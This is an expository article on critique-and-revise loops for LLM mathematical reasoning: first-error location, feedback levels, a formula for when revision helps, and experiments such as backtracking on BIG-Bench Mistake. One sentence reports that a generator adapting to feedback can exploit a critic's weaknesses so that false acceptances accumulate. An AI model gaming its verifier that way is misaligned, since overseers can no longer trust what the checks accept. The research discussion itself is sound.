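# Using step critiques to guide revision of faulty reasoning

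## How a critique-and-revise loop works

A large language model can solve a mathematics problem by writing out its reasoning in steps before giving an answer. Writing out the steps lets a second reader, human or machine, find where the reasoning went wrong. In a critique-and-revise loop, a model writes a solution, a checker reports what is wrong with it, and the same model writes a new solution based on the old one and the report.

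Such loops are now used in research mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Rethlas, an open-source system in which one agent drafts a proof and another referees it. The referee's report lists critical errors, gaps and repair hints, and the two agents alternate until a report lists no errors or gaps. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) presents Aletheia, an agent that works similarly. In the flowchart from Google DeepMind (2026), a verifier passes correct solutions to the output and sends those that need minor fixes to a reviser.

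A checker's report can be as short as a verdict or a row of numbers, one per step. A longer report identifies the step that failed and gives the reason, and perhaps a correction. It takes more work to produce and contains more that could be false, so it matters whether a model gets anything from the words that it would not get from the numbers.

### The generator, the critic and the first error

Take a small problem: how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 3? Suppose a model answers like this.

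1. There are 50 multiples of 2.
2. There are 33 multiples of 3.
3. That makes 50 + 33 = 83 numbers to exclude.
4. 100 − 83 = 17, so the answer is 17.

The right answer is 33. Step 3 counts the 16 multiples of 6 twice, so the number to exclude is 83 − 16 = 67.

The generator is the model that writes the solution and later revises it. The critic checks the solution and produces feedback. It can be the same model under a different prompt, a separately trained model, or an ordinary program. A program that never accepts a wrong solution or rejects a right one is an exact checker (some papers say "sound verifier"). Other critics pass some wrong solutions and raise false alarms, flagging correct solutions as wrong. When one model plays both roles, the critic may share the generator's blind spots, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that self-correction gets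 worse when it does.

Step 3 is the first error, meaning the earliest step that is wrong given the problem and the steps before it. Step 4 is harder to classify because its subtraction is correct but its conclusion is false. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a step that computes x = 2 where x should be 3. Every later step may follow valid algebra and still use the wrong number. *ProcessBench* therefore asked the experts who labelled its 3,400 solutions to identify only the earliest error.

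Other researchers use a fixed rule to judge the steps that follow a mistake. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had annotators mark the first major mistake and then labelled every step after it incorrect. Under the labelling prompt in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later paragraph fails if it relies on a wrong one, and *Hard2Verify* (2025) has a similar rule. Step 4 of the example fails under all of these rules, though it would pass a critic that checked only its arithmetic. The choice of rule has no effect on step 3, which is one good reason for a critic to stop there. Another is that step 4 has to change once step 3 does, so a comment on step 4 is wasted. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, add that stopping at the first mistake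 keeps human labour down, since judging a solution without an answer key already amounts to finding its first mistake.

A critic can keep checking after it finds the first error. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, instruct their critic to skip anything that relies on a critical error but keep checking independent parts, such as the other cases in a proof by cases. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) likewise uses a prompt to have later steps reported only if they introduce new, independent errors.

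The definition needs one change for long reasoning, because models now often make a mistake, then notice and fix it a few lines later. *OPV* (2025) treats a step as correct if a later step properly corrects it, and *InT* (2026) counts an error as critical only if the solution never recovers from it. If step 4 of the example had ended with the correction that the multiples of 6 appear in both counts and that the number to exclude is 67, there would be no error left to report.

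On hard problems, even experts disagree about where the first error is. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, added up to two more until three agreed, and discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. Among the flawed solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level set, the first three annotators had agreed only 47.8% of the time. A critic's accuracy at locating errors is measured against labels like these. Earlier language models were poor at locating errors on the BIG-Bench Mistake benchmark, but *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that newer reasoning models are beginning to manage it.

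### The loop as an algorithm

Here, $x$ is the problem, $y_r$ is the solution after $r$ revisions, $c_r$ is the critique of that solution, and $R$ is the maximum number of rounds. The version of the loop below follows Chen's *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026).

1. The generator reads $x$ and writes $y_0$. Set $r = 0$.
2. The critic reads $x$ and $y_r$ and writes $c_r$.
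3. If $c_r$ reports no error, return $y_r$ and stop.
4. Otherwise the generator reads $x$, $y_r$ and $c_r$ and writes $y_{r+1}$. Add 1 to $r$.
5. If $r < R$, go back to line 2. If $r = R$, return $y_R$.

With $R = 1$ and a good critic, $y_0$ gives 17, $c_0$ identifies an error in step 3, and $y_1$ removes the overlap and gives 33. The loop doesn't check its last revision, so it would return $y_1$ even if it were wrong. Systems that need a trustworthy output use stricter stopping rules. Huang and Yang run their verifier five times on a finished solution and accept it only if it passes every time. They reject a solution if its serious faults persist from round to round. Aletheia can also report that it has failed to solve the problem.

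Designs differ in how much context each model receives. Chen's generator sees only the latest solution and its critique. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) keeps every earlier solution and critique in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. In Rethlas, the author model keeps its whole history, including dead ends, but each draft goes to a referee with an empty context. Liu chose this because the reasoning behind a draft would distract the referee from the draft itself.

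More rounds do not reliably help. One of Chen's generator-critic pairs scored 67.7%, 63.1%, 71.1% and 72.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, as the number of rounds, $R$, went from one to four. The generator alone scored 71.5%. Each score comes from a single run with a standard error of roughly three points, so much of the variation may be noise. But a round can do damage if the critic wrongly flags a correct solution and the generator rewrites it.

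### Five levels of feedback

Line 2 of the algorithm does not specify what the critic puts in $c_r$. The table shows the example at five levels of detail, from least to most. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Level | What the generator reads |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | The solution is wrong. |
| Step scores | 0.98, 0.97, 0.06, 0.04 |
| Location | The first wrong step is step 3. |
| Explanation | Step 3 is wrong because it counts numbers divisible by both 2 and 3 twice. |
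| Hint | Subtract the 16 multiples of 6 from 83, then subtract the result from 100. |

A verdict alone doesn't show which of the four steps is wrong. Comparing the final answer with a key is also a weaker test than checking the steps, because faulty steps can still lead to a correct answer. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues' annotators found faulty steps in 3.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and in 51.8% on Omni-MATH. In the divisibility problem, "There are 33 multiples of 3, so the answer is 33" would pass an answer check even though the reasoning makes no sense.

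A step score is a number that estimates whether a step is correct, without giving a reason. Models trained to produce these scores are called process reward models. If the scores are accurate, they are enough to locate the error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error and counts the solution as correct if no step scores below 0.5. In the table, this rule picks step 3, and it would still pick step 3 if the scorer gave step 4 a high score for its correct subtraction.

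A fair test of whether explaining an error helps revision compares accurate step scores with an accurate explanation that locates the error, because both show where the error is and only the explanation gives the reason. If an experiment instead compares an explained critique with a bare verdict that doesn't locate the error, and the critique does better, it may have measured only the benefit of knowing where the error is.

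Step scores are not always accurate. Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that the open process reward models of the time located errors less well than general models prompted to write critiques, and that they generalised badly to harder problems. Some scorers also learn to predict whether a partial solution will end in the right answer, rather than whether each step is correct. Such a score could stay high through a wrong step if the generator usually recovers from that kind of mistake, so the first dip would not mark the error.

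Explaining why a step is wrong may help the generator more than only identifying the step. Suppose the generator learns only that step 3, which says 50 + 33 = 83, is wrong. It may redo the sum, get 83 again, and change nothing, because the mistake was the decision to add. If step 3 had said 50 + 33 = 73, the location would have been enough. Explanations probably matter most when the faulty step looks right on its own, and matter little for slips, though this is a guess from one example. Location alone is still useful, since the models in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) could use it to correct their outputs.

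Explaining an error can come close to giving a hint for fixing it. Saying that step 3 counts some numbers twice explains the error but leaves the generator little to work out, and adding that there are 16 such numbers nearly gives it the correction. Some published critics only identify or explain errors, while others also suggest how to fix them. Huang and Yang require an explanation for every issue and forbid their verifier to correct anything. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* asks for a short quotation showing where the error is and one sentence on what is wrong, with up to five candidate locations if the critic is unsure. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025), the verifier returns a position in the proof and evidence of the issue. Rethlas, by contrast, asks for repair hints, and Madaan and colleagues want feedback that names a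 concrete action.

*Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample critique that goes further still. It judges the steps in order up to the first wrong one, explains the mistake, and gives both the corrected inequality and the correct final count. A generator that answers correctly after reading this critique may only have copied the count, so when a paper reports that critiques help, it is worth checking what they contain.

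### Three ways to revise, and another use for a critic

Line 4 of the algorithm also leaves something open, namely how much of the old solution survives.

The generator can start over. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a note on why its last attempt failed, stores the note in memory, and starts the next attempt from scratch with the note in view. In the example, this discards two correct steps but lets the generator change its method. It could avoid the overlap by counting the numbers that leave remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6, which gives 32 up to 96, plus 97.

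The model can instead rewrite the whole solution with the old one in its context, as Self-Refine and Chen's loop do. It can easily copy the correct steps, but nothing prevents it from changing them, so it may introduce an error in step 1 while fixing step 3.

The third option is to keep everything before the first error, delete the rest and continue from there. Steps 1 and 2 stay, and the generator writes a new step 3. This depends heavily on the critic locating the error correctly, and naming a step too late is worse than naming one too early. If the critic names step 2, the generator redoes one good step and wastes a little computing time. If the critic names step 4, the 83 stays in the kept part and the answer will very likely be 17 again. *InT* uses a variant in which the critic writes a replacement step and the generator continues from it. The replacement can come before the error, to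 avoid it, or after it, to recognise the mistake and recover.

A critique-and-revise loop differs from resampling, where the generator draws a fresh solution, or a fresh continuation from some step, with no feedback in the prompt. Xi and colleagues also distinguish a third case, in which the generator revises its old solution without a critique. Both alternatives are useful controls, because if the generator does as well without the critique, the critique contributed nothing.

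A critic can also help without the generator reading its output. The generator writes many candidate solutions, the critic scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its steps are correct; the invented scores in the table would give about 0.002. Their system chose this way among up to 1,860 solutions per problem and answered 78.2% of a test set of competition problems correctly. Ranking needs only one number per candidate, not a written reason. Results on ranking are therefore good evidence that judging individual steps is useful, but not evidence on whether written critiques help revision. Whether ranking or revising makes better use of the same computing power is a separate question.

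### Where the method came from

Researchers used feedback on steps to rank solutions before they used it to revise them. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome supervision, which judges only the final answer, with process supervision, which judges the steps. On grade-school word problems the two gave similar rates of wrong answers, 23.5% for outcome supervision and 22.3% for process supervision in the simplest setting. But to get the reasoning right, the researchers needed feedback on steps or a model trained to imitate it. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels on steps and used harder problems, on which a scorer trained on steps clearly beat one trained on outcomes.

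Two papers from March 2023 gave the feedback to the generator. In one of them, Self-Refine, a single model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it for up to four rounds, with no extra training. Madaan and colleagues reported large gains on tasks such as dialogue but almost none in mathematics, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT from 74.8% to 75.0%. The critique was at fault, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source revealed whether the current answer was wrong, the gains grew to five points or more.

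Reflexion starts from such an outside signal. An evaluator scores the attempt, often as pass or fail, and a separate model uses that score to write the note for the next attempt. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the notes added 8 points over showing the generator only its last attempt, which is early evidence that written feedback can help. But the evaluator compared answers with the correct ones, so the notes only had to explain failures that had already been detected.

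*REFINER* is the closest predecessor of the loop described here. Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) trained a small separate critic on solutions they had deliberately damaged, for example by changing a number or an operator or leaving out a step. Because they knew what they had damaged, they could generate matching feedback from templates without human labellers. Each piece of feedback has an error type and, optionally, a position and a hint. A typical one is "the operator in #0 is incorrect", where #0 is the first equation. They also trained the generator to rewrite its equations using this feedback. At test time, the loop stops when the critic outputs "No hint".

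On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the share of exactly correct equations from a small generator rose from 34.1% to 47.2% when it was trained with a critic and received the critic's feedback at test time. The trained generator reached 39.8% without the critic at test time, so part of the gain came from training and part from the feedback. With three rounds of feedback from a perfect critic, instead of one round from the trained critic, it reached 66.0%. The trained critic also raised GPT-3.5's final-answer accuracy from 67.1% to 70.6%, compared with 67.6% for Self-Refine, even though GPT-3.5 had never trained with the critic.

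Paul and colleagues conclude that detailed textual feedback works better than a scalar reward, because the same small generator reached only 31.5% after reinforcement learning with such a reward. The comparison is loose, because that reward measured word overlap with a reference solution and was used only during training, which makes it very different from a step score shown to a generator during revision. The experiments also didn't test showing the generator an error's location without its type.

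The generator's performance depends on the critic's accuracy. Replacing a quarter of a perfect critic's output with random feedback at test time made the generator do worse than it did with the ordinary trained critic. Once more than half was random, the feedback did significant harm. A generator trained on feedback that was more than three-quarters random learned not to use its critic's feedback.

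Correct feedback did not always produce a correct revision either. Here, uptake means whether the generator's next solution changes in response to a correct critique. Paul and colleagues examined 100 word problems by hand and found cases where the critic was right but the new equation was still wrong. They left open whether the generator had failed to follow the feedback or the feedback was too ambiguous to follow. Some of their templates make the second explanation plausible. For example, if the divisibility solution is written as 100 − (50 + 33), the closest template is "An operator is missing", which does not say which operator is missing or where.

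## A calculation of when revision raises accuracy

A round of revision turns some wrong solutions into right ones and some right ones into wrong ones. Accuracy rises only if the first group is larger. Five numbers decide this:

- $a$ is the generator's initial accuracy.
- $r$ is the share of wrong solutions that the critic flags.
- $c$ is the share of those flagged wrong solutions that the generator fixes.
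- $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of right solutions that the critic flags.
- $k$ is the share of falsely flagged solutions that stay right after revision.

### The gain from one round

A wrong solution becomes right if the critic flags it and the generator then fixes it, which adds $(1-a)rc$ to accuracy. A right solution becomes wrong if the critic raises a false alarm and the generator spoils it, which subtracts $af(1-k)$. The gain is therefore

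$$(1-a)rc - af(1-k).$$

The table shows what happens to 1,000 solutions in one round at these invented rates: $r = 0.7$, $c = 0.5$, $f = 0.1$ and $k = 0.5$.

| | Initial accuracy 60% | Initial accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 400 | 50 |
| Wrong and flagged | 280 | 35 |
| Fixed | 140 | 17.5 |
| Right solutions | 600 | 950 |
| Right but flagged | 60 | 95 |
| Spoiled | 30 | 47.5 |
| Change in accuracy | +11 points | −3 points |

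The critic is equally good in both columns. But at 95% there is little left to fix, and 95 of the 130 flagged solutions were right all along. The gain is zero when initial accuracy equals

$$a^* = \frac{rc}{rc + f(1-k)} = \frac{0.35}{0.40} = 0.875.$$

Revision helps below this break-even point and hurts above it. Written in odds, the condition for a gain separates the critic's part from the generator's:

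$$\frac{a}{1-a} < \frac{r}{f} \times \frac{c}{1-k}.$$

Here the critic's factor is 7 and the generator's is 1, so revision raises accuracy until the odds that a solution is already correct reach 7 to 1, or 87.5%. If the generator revised every solution regardless of the critic, the critic's factor would be 1 and the break-even point would drop to 50%.

An easy improvement is to check each solution twice and revise only what the critic flags both times. This lowers $r$ to 0.49 and $f$ to 0.01, so the generator with 95% accuracy gains 0.75 points instead of losing 3. It works only if the two checks are independent, but a critic that misreads a correct step once will probably misread it again.

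*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same balance from paired counts of answers before and after a revision. On a fixed set of problems, the balance holds exactly without an independence assumption because it only counts answers. Applying rates measured on one set to another does require that assumption, and the table makes it by holding $r$ and $c$ fixed while $a$ rises. A generator that is right 95% of the time has probably stopped making the easy mistakes, so its remaining errors may be harder to catch and fix, and it could lose more than 3 points. In Reitich's arithmetic tests, when the mix of difficulty levels changed, accuracy predictions were off by an average of 7.1 points using pooled rates and 3.8 points using rates measured separately for each level.

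### What false alarms did to GPT-4

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their answer, and then use the review to answer again. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. The researchers then used the answer key to stop the loop whenever the current answer was right, which sets $f$ to zero and leaves only the positive term of the formula. With this change, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% and GPT-3.5 to 84.3%.

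GPT-4's right answers fell from 191 to 183 in the first round of revision. It had only nine wrong answers to fix, so Reitich calculates that it must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. That is 4% to 9% of its original right answers, compared with 5% in the invented example.

The drop in accuracy also depended on the wording of the request. Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5% in one round when Huang and colleagues asked it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when they asked it to verify its answer and explain. So $f$ and $k$ depend on the prompt as well as the model.

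All of these models are now old, and later results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models without outside feedback. Revision lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 cases on GSM8K, 9 of 26 on a causal-inference test, and 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, even though it made 19% of its right answers wrong while correcting 35% of its wrong ones. At those rates, the break-even point is an initial accuracy of about 65%, so much of the large gain came from the model's very low starting accuracy.

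### More than one round

What happens if the round repeats? Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, assume that the repair and damage rates stay constant. In the notation used here, accuracy after $t$ rounds is then

$$A_t = a^* - \alpha^t (a^* - a), \qquad \alpha = 1 - f(1-k) - rc.$$

With the invented rates, $\alpha$ is 0.6, so each round closes 40% of the distance to 87.5%. A generator that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 71%, 78% and then 82% over three rounds, while one that starts at 95% falls to 92% and then 90%. Both converge on 87.5%, the break-even point. Yang and colleagues measured one round, predicted accuracy in later rounds, and compared the predictions with the results of asking the question again for five rounds. The predictions fitted closely across eight models and eight datasets.

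Their two parameters come from an earlier paper by the same group, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which separates a model's ability to keep right answers (confidence) from its ability to fix wrong ones (critique). The paper reports a trade-off between the two when researchers use prompts or examples to change a model's behaviour. In the formula, a prompt that raises $rc$ tends to raise $f(1-k)$ as well.

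An average can include questions on both sides of the break-even point, so *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of model to each question separately. It skips revision when the generator's estimated chance of being right is already above the threshold.

Yang and colleagues' equation puts every solution through every round. Chen's loop stops as soon as the critic finds no error, which changes the result considerably. With the invented rates and no limit on rounds, a solution that starts right ends right 97.5% of the time, and one that starts wrong ends right 52.5% of the time. The 60% generator finishes at 79.5%, because the loop never rechecks a solution once the critic has missed its error. The 95% generator finishes at 95.25%. Later false alarms can't affect its accepted solutions, and the critic rechecks the ones that revision spoiled.

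*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published match to this derivation, and its four parameters correspond to $r$, $c$, $f$ and $k$. Its method uses repeated critic votes to estimate the probability that the current solution is right, and revises only while that probability is below $c/(c+1-k)$. In a stress test with prompts that made revision harmful, five forced rounds lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM8K from 70.0% to 11.6%. With the stopping rule, final accuracy was 72.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from never revising.

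Treating the rates as constant over many rounds is a simplification. The generator will tend to fix the easy errors first, so $c$ should fall. The critic can also become less accurate. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that a generator adapting to past feedback can find solutions that exploit the critic's weaknesses, so false acceptances accumulate.

### What location buys

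The value of $c$, taken as given so far, depends on the critic's feedback. Suppose a solution has $n$ steps, and each is right with probability $p$ if the steps before it are right. A restart succeeds with probability $p^n$. If the critic locates the first error at step $t$, the generator can keep the first $t-1$ steps and continue from there, which succeeds with probability $p^{\,n-t+1}$.

With ten steps and $p = 0.9$, a restart succeeds 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). A continuation from step 8 needs only three correct steps, so it succeeds 73% of the time ($0.9^3$). A critique that locates the error without explaining it therefore roughly doubles the chance of success.

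Step 8 is a generous choice, though. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found that the correct steps before the first error made up 34% of the solution on average. In a ten-step solution that puts the error around step 4, where a continuation succeeds 48% of the time. If the error is in step 1, locating it saves no correct steps. The paper also found 8 problems out of 30 on the AIME 2025 competition that a model failed in 32 full attempts but solved at least once from a correct prefix. That comparison favors the prefixes, because the researchers drew 32 continuations from each one, up to 1,024 attempts at one problem.

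The calculation also assumes that every step before the named one is right. If each of the seven kept steps has a 2% chance of containing an undetected error, the 73% falls to about 63%. More retries don't remove these errors. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze a loop that keeps each step once it passes a check. They show that extra retries make the loop less likely to run out of attempts but don't change the error rate among accepted steps. Only a better generator or a better check can lower that rate.

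### What an explanation buys

Now suppose the mistake at step 8 is systematic, so that the generator repeats it four times in five. Step 8 is then correct with probability 0.2, and the continuation succeeds only $0.2 \times 0.9^2$, or 16%, of the time. An explanation that restores the probability at that step to 0.9 raises the continuation's success rate back to 73%.

Knowing where a systematic error is still helps, since a full restart would succeed only 8% of the time. But adding an explanation of the error multiplies the chance of success by a further 4.5.

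After a random slip, by contrast, the generator already has a 0.9 chance of getting step 8 right on a second try, so even a perfect explanation could raise the continuation's accuracy only from 73% to 81%. This result agrees with the guess from the divisibility problem that an explanation should matter most for systematic errors, such as counting the multiples of 6 twice, and little for slips.

Sampling can partly replace an explanation. If each continuation has a 16% chance of being right, eight independent continuations would include at least one right solution 76% of the time, and an exact checker could identify it. Retries don't help with the errors studied in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), where 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer as the first. Fixing those errors requires new information or a different method.

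If every error is systematic and the other rates are unchanged, putting these values of $c$ into the gain formula gives a generator with 60% accuracy a gain of 1.5 points from the error's location alone and 17 points with the explanation. Adding the explanation also raises the break-even point from 69% to 91%.

False alarms come with explanations too, and a confident but wrong reason may persuade the generator to abandon a right solution that it would have kept if told only a step number. With explanations and $k$ still at 0.5, a generator at 90% gains 0.6 points. If false explanations always spoil the solution, $k$ is zero and the generator loses 3.9 points, slightly more than the 3.4 it loses with location alone. One result in Reitich makes this a real worry. Giving a model extra material from another model while it revised working programs raised the number it broke from 28 to 100 out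 of 357. The material was not a critique, so the result is only suggestive.

### Where independence fails

The "four times in five" figure was invented, but repeated mistakes are common. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) drew 24 independent solutions per problem from two small open models. On the MATH-500 set of competition problems, 46% and 47% of the models' wrong answers matched an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. On the MBPP+ programming set, 77% and 78% of failures exactly reproduced an earlier failing test output.

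Having the old solution in view makes repetition much more likely. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a given wrong answer turned up in about 17% of independent samples. When the model saw its old solution and was asked to check it without feedback, it repeated the wrong answer 73% of the time. When it was also told that the answer was wrong, it did so 61% of the time. In programming, where the feedback included the failing test's output, repeats fell by more, from 85% to 55%. This is consistent with specific feedback reducing repetition more than a verdict does, but the difference between the tasks could also explain it. Hiding the old solution also helped. When told only that its answer was wrong, Qwen3-8B fixed 53% of its wrong mathematics answers with the old solution hidden and 31% with it in view.

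Stronger models may need explanations more. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that a model's wrong samples often share a single answer, and that this happens more in larger and reasoning-oriented models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) classed 62% of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation mistakes, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model, whose errors were more often in set-up or logic.

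Steps within a solution are not independent either. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) finds that on most tasks, models, including reasoning models, are more likely to get a later part wrong if they got earlier parts wrong. This favours deleting everything from the first error onwards over rewriting with the mistakes still in context. Later steps may also be harder, as *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) proposes. If steps 8 to 10 each had a 0.7 chance of being correct, a restart would succeed 16% of the time and a continuation 34%. Knowing the error's location would still double the chance of success, but both chances would be much lower than if the later steps were no harder.

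When the prefix is good, continuations behave roughly as the prefix calculation predicts. In *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (2025), continuations of Llama-3.1-8B's correct solutions succeeded 54.2% of the time with nothing kept and 96.2% with the first 512 tokens kept. By contrast, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, cut failed solutions at ten evenly spaced points and found that continuations often succeeded from early cuts, but the success rate dropped sharply at later cuts and stayed low. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives an example where a model keeps the first three-quarters of a flawed solution and continues with similar wrong reasoning. Neither result shows that a generator repeats its mistake from an error-free prefix, because the kept part may already contain the error.

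Jeon and colleagues also found that a short instruction such as "Solve with a different way." did almost nothing when they inserted it into the model's own reasoning, but raised success substantially when they sent it as a new user message. Because that instruction contains no information about the error, some of the benefit of an explained critique could come from the interruption alone. An experiment can rule this out only if it interrupts the comparison group too.

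## Experiments that reveal only where the error is

In the prefix calculation, knowing where the error was helped even without an explanation. The best-known test of this idea is *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, which Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues released in 2023 and published in 2024. They split self-correction into finding a mistake and repairing it, and measured each separately.

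### Backtracking from a marked step

Measuring repair alone requires solutions whose first error is already known. PaLM 2 Unicorn, a Google model from 2023, wrote 2,186 solutions across five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic and closing sequences of brackets. For the first four tasks, at least three people read each solution and stopped at the first wrong step. A program labelled most of the bracket solutions.

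The resulting dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, deliberately uses artificial tasks because errors in them are hard to dispute. Annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly, far more than doctoral-level readers of Olympiad solutions did. The annotators' Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.98 or higher on every task they labelled (1 is perfect agreement).

Tyen and colleagues then repaired the solutions by a method they call backtracking:

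1. The generator writes a solution at temperature 0, which means it always takes its most likely next word.
2. If the label puts the first error at step $t$, the system deletes step $t$ and everything after it.
3. The generator writes a new step $t$ at temperature 1, which allows more variety. It gets up to eight tries to produce a step that differs from the deleted one.
4. The generator completes the solution at temperature 0.

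The generator receives only the problem and the kept steps, with no feedback or indication that an earlier attempt failed. The label affects only what the system deletes and which step has to change.

Forcing step $t$ to change may help with the systematic mistakes described earlier. A generator that repeats its mistake 80% of the time would have an 83% chance of producing something different at least once in eight tries. But the system only compares the text of the two steps, so the same mistake in new words would pass the check.

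As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure from a randomly chosen step. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that each version corrected and the percentage of right answers that it made wrong.

| Task | Average steps | Repaired, labelled step | Repaired, random step | Spoiled, labelled step | Spoiled, random step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
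| Shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Brackets | 24.5 | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Giving the generator the correct error location repaired 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as giving it a random one, and the ratio was highest for the longest solutions. Since the generator never learned what was wrong, this is good evidence that location helps even without an explanation. If anything, the comparison understates the benefit, because a random choice in a five-step solution often hits the first error, and choosing an earlier step also keeps only correct steps. The experiment didn't include a full restart, so it can't show how much keeping the earlier steps helped compared with starting again.

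Even when the generator was given the exact location of the error, 56% to 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong. Some of those failures may be systematic mistakes that an explanation would have fixed, and others may be new mistakes in later steps. The experiment can't separate the two, because no condition gave the generator an explanation.

Even with perfect labels for where the error was, backtracking made some right answers wrong, because it also reruns solutions that reached the right answer through a faulty step. On the shuffled objects task, three of the 45 right answers became wrong.

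Tyen and colleagues convert the shuffled-object rates into overall accuracy. A generator that starts at 50% would rise to 68.6%, and one at 99% would fall to 92.8%. Under the gain formula, the break-even starting accuracy is about 87%, compared with 75% for a random location. The drop from 99% is probably overstated. It rests on three solutions, and a generator that accurate would presumably reach fewer of its right answers by luck.

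### How accurate the location must be

A real critic will sometimes name the wrong step. To see how much that matters, Tyen and colleagues simulated critics that gave the labelled location at different rates and a wrong location the rest of the time. On most tasks, once the critic was right about 60% to 70% of the time, the share of wrong answers that revision fixed exceeded the share of right answers it spoiled.

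This threshold suits a generator that starts at 50% accuracy. By the gain formula, a more accurate generator needs a better critic.

No model of the time reached 60% accuracy overall. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% when it judged the steps one at a time and 39.8% when it read the whole solution and named a step. Asking it to reason before each verdict raised its accuracy from 65.3% to 90.7% on shuffled objects but lowered it from 67.7% to 10.3% on logical deduction. Across models, more elaborate checking produced more false alarms. The researchers suspect that each extra call is another chance to report a mistake that isn't there.

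A much smaller model was tested on finding mistakes in each of five tasks in turn, after training on the other four. It beat PaLM 2 Unicorn on four of the five, but its best score was 37.7%. The results suggest that models can learn to find errors and apply that skill to new tasks, though the scores are far too low for useful backtracking.

### A trained locator and a trained reviser

Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *GLoRe*, replaced the human labels with a step scorer trained from Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. To label the training data, they had the generator write eight continuations from each step of a solution and counted the step as good if any of them reached the right answer. On GSM8K, the 13B scorer classified 81% of steps correctly, compared with 73% for a scorer trained only on whether the final answer was correct.

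A second model then revised the solution. Its input was the problem and the old solution, with a marker before the first step that the scorer rejected. For comparison, the researchers put the marker at the start of the solution, which indicated that the solution was wrong but not where. They trained one model to do both kinds of revision, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of knowing the error's location. The table gives the percentage of wrong solutions that each kind of revision repaired.

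| Feedback to the reviser | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | SVAMP, 7B | SVAMP, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 20.3 | 28.1 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Location from the final-answer scorer | 18.2 | 26.2 | 9.0 | 22.9 |
| Location from the step scorer | 21.1 | 28.3 | 11.0 | 23.7 |
| Either a verdict-only revision or one from the step scorer's location | 28.0 | 41.2 | 19.0 | 37.0 |

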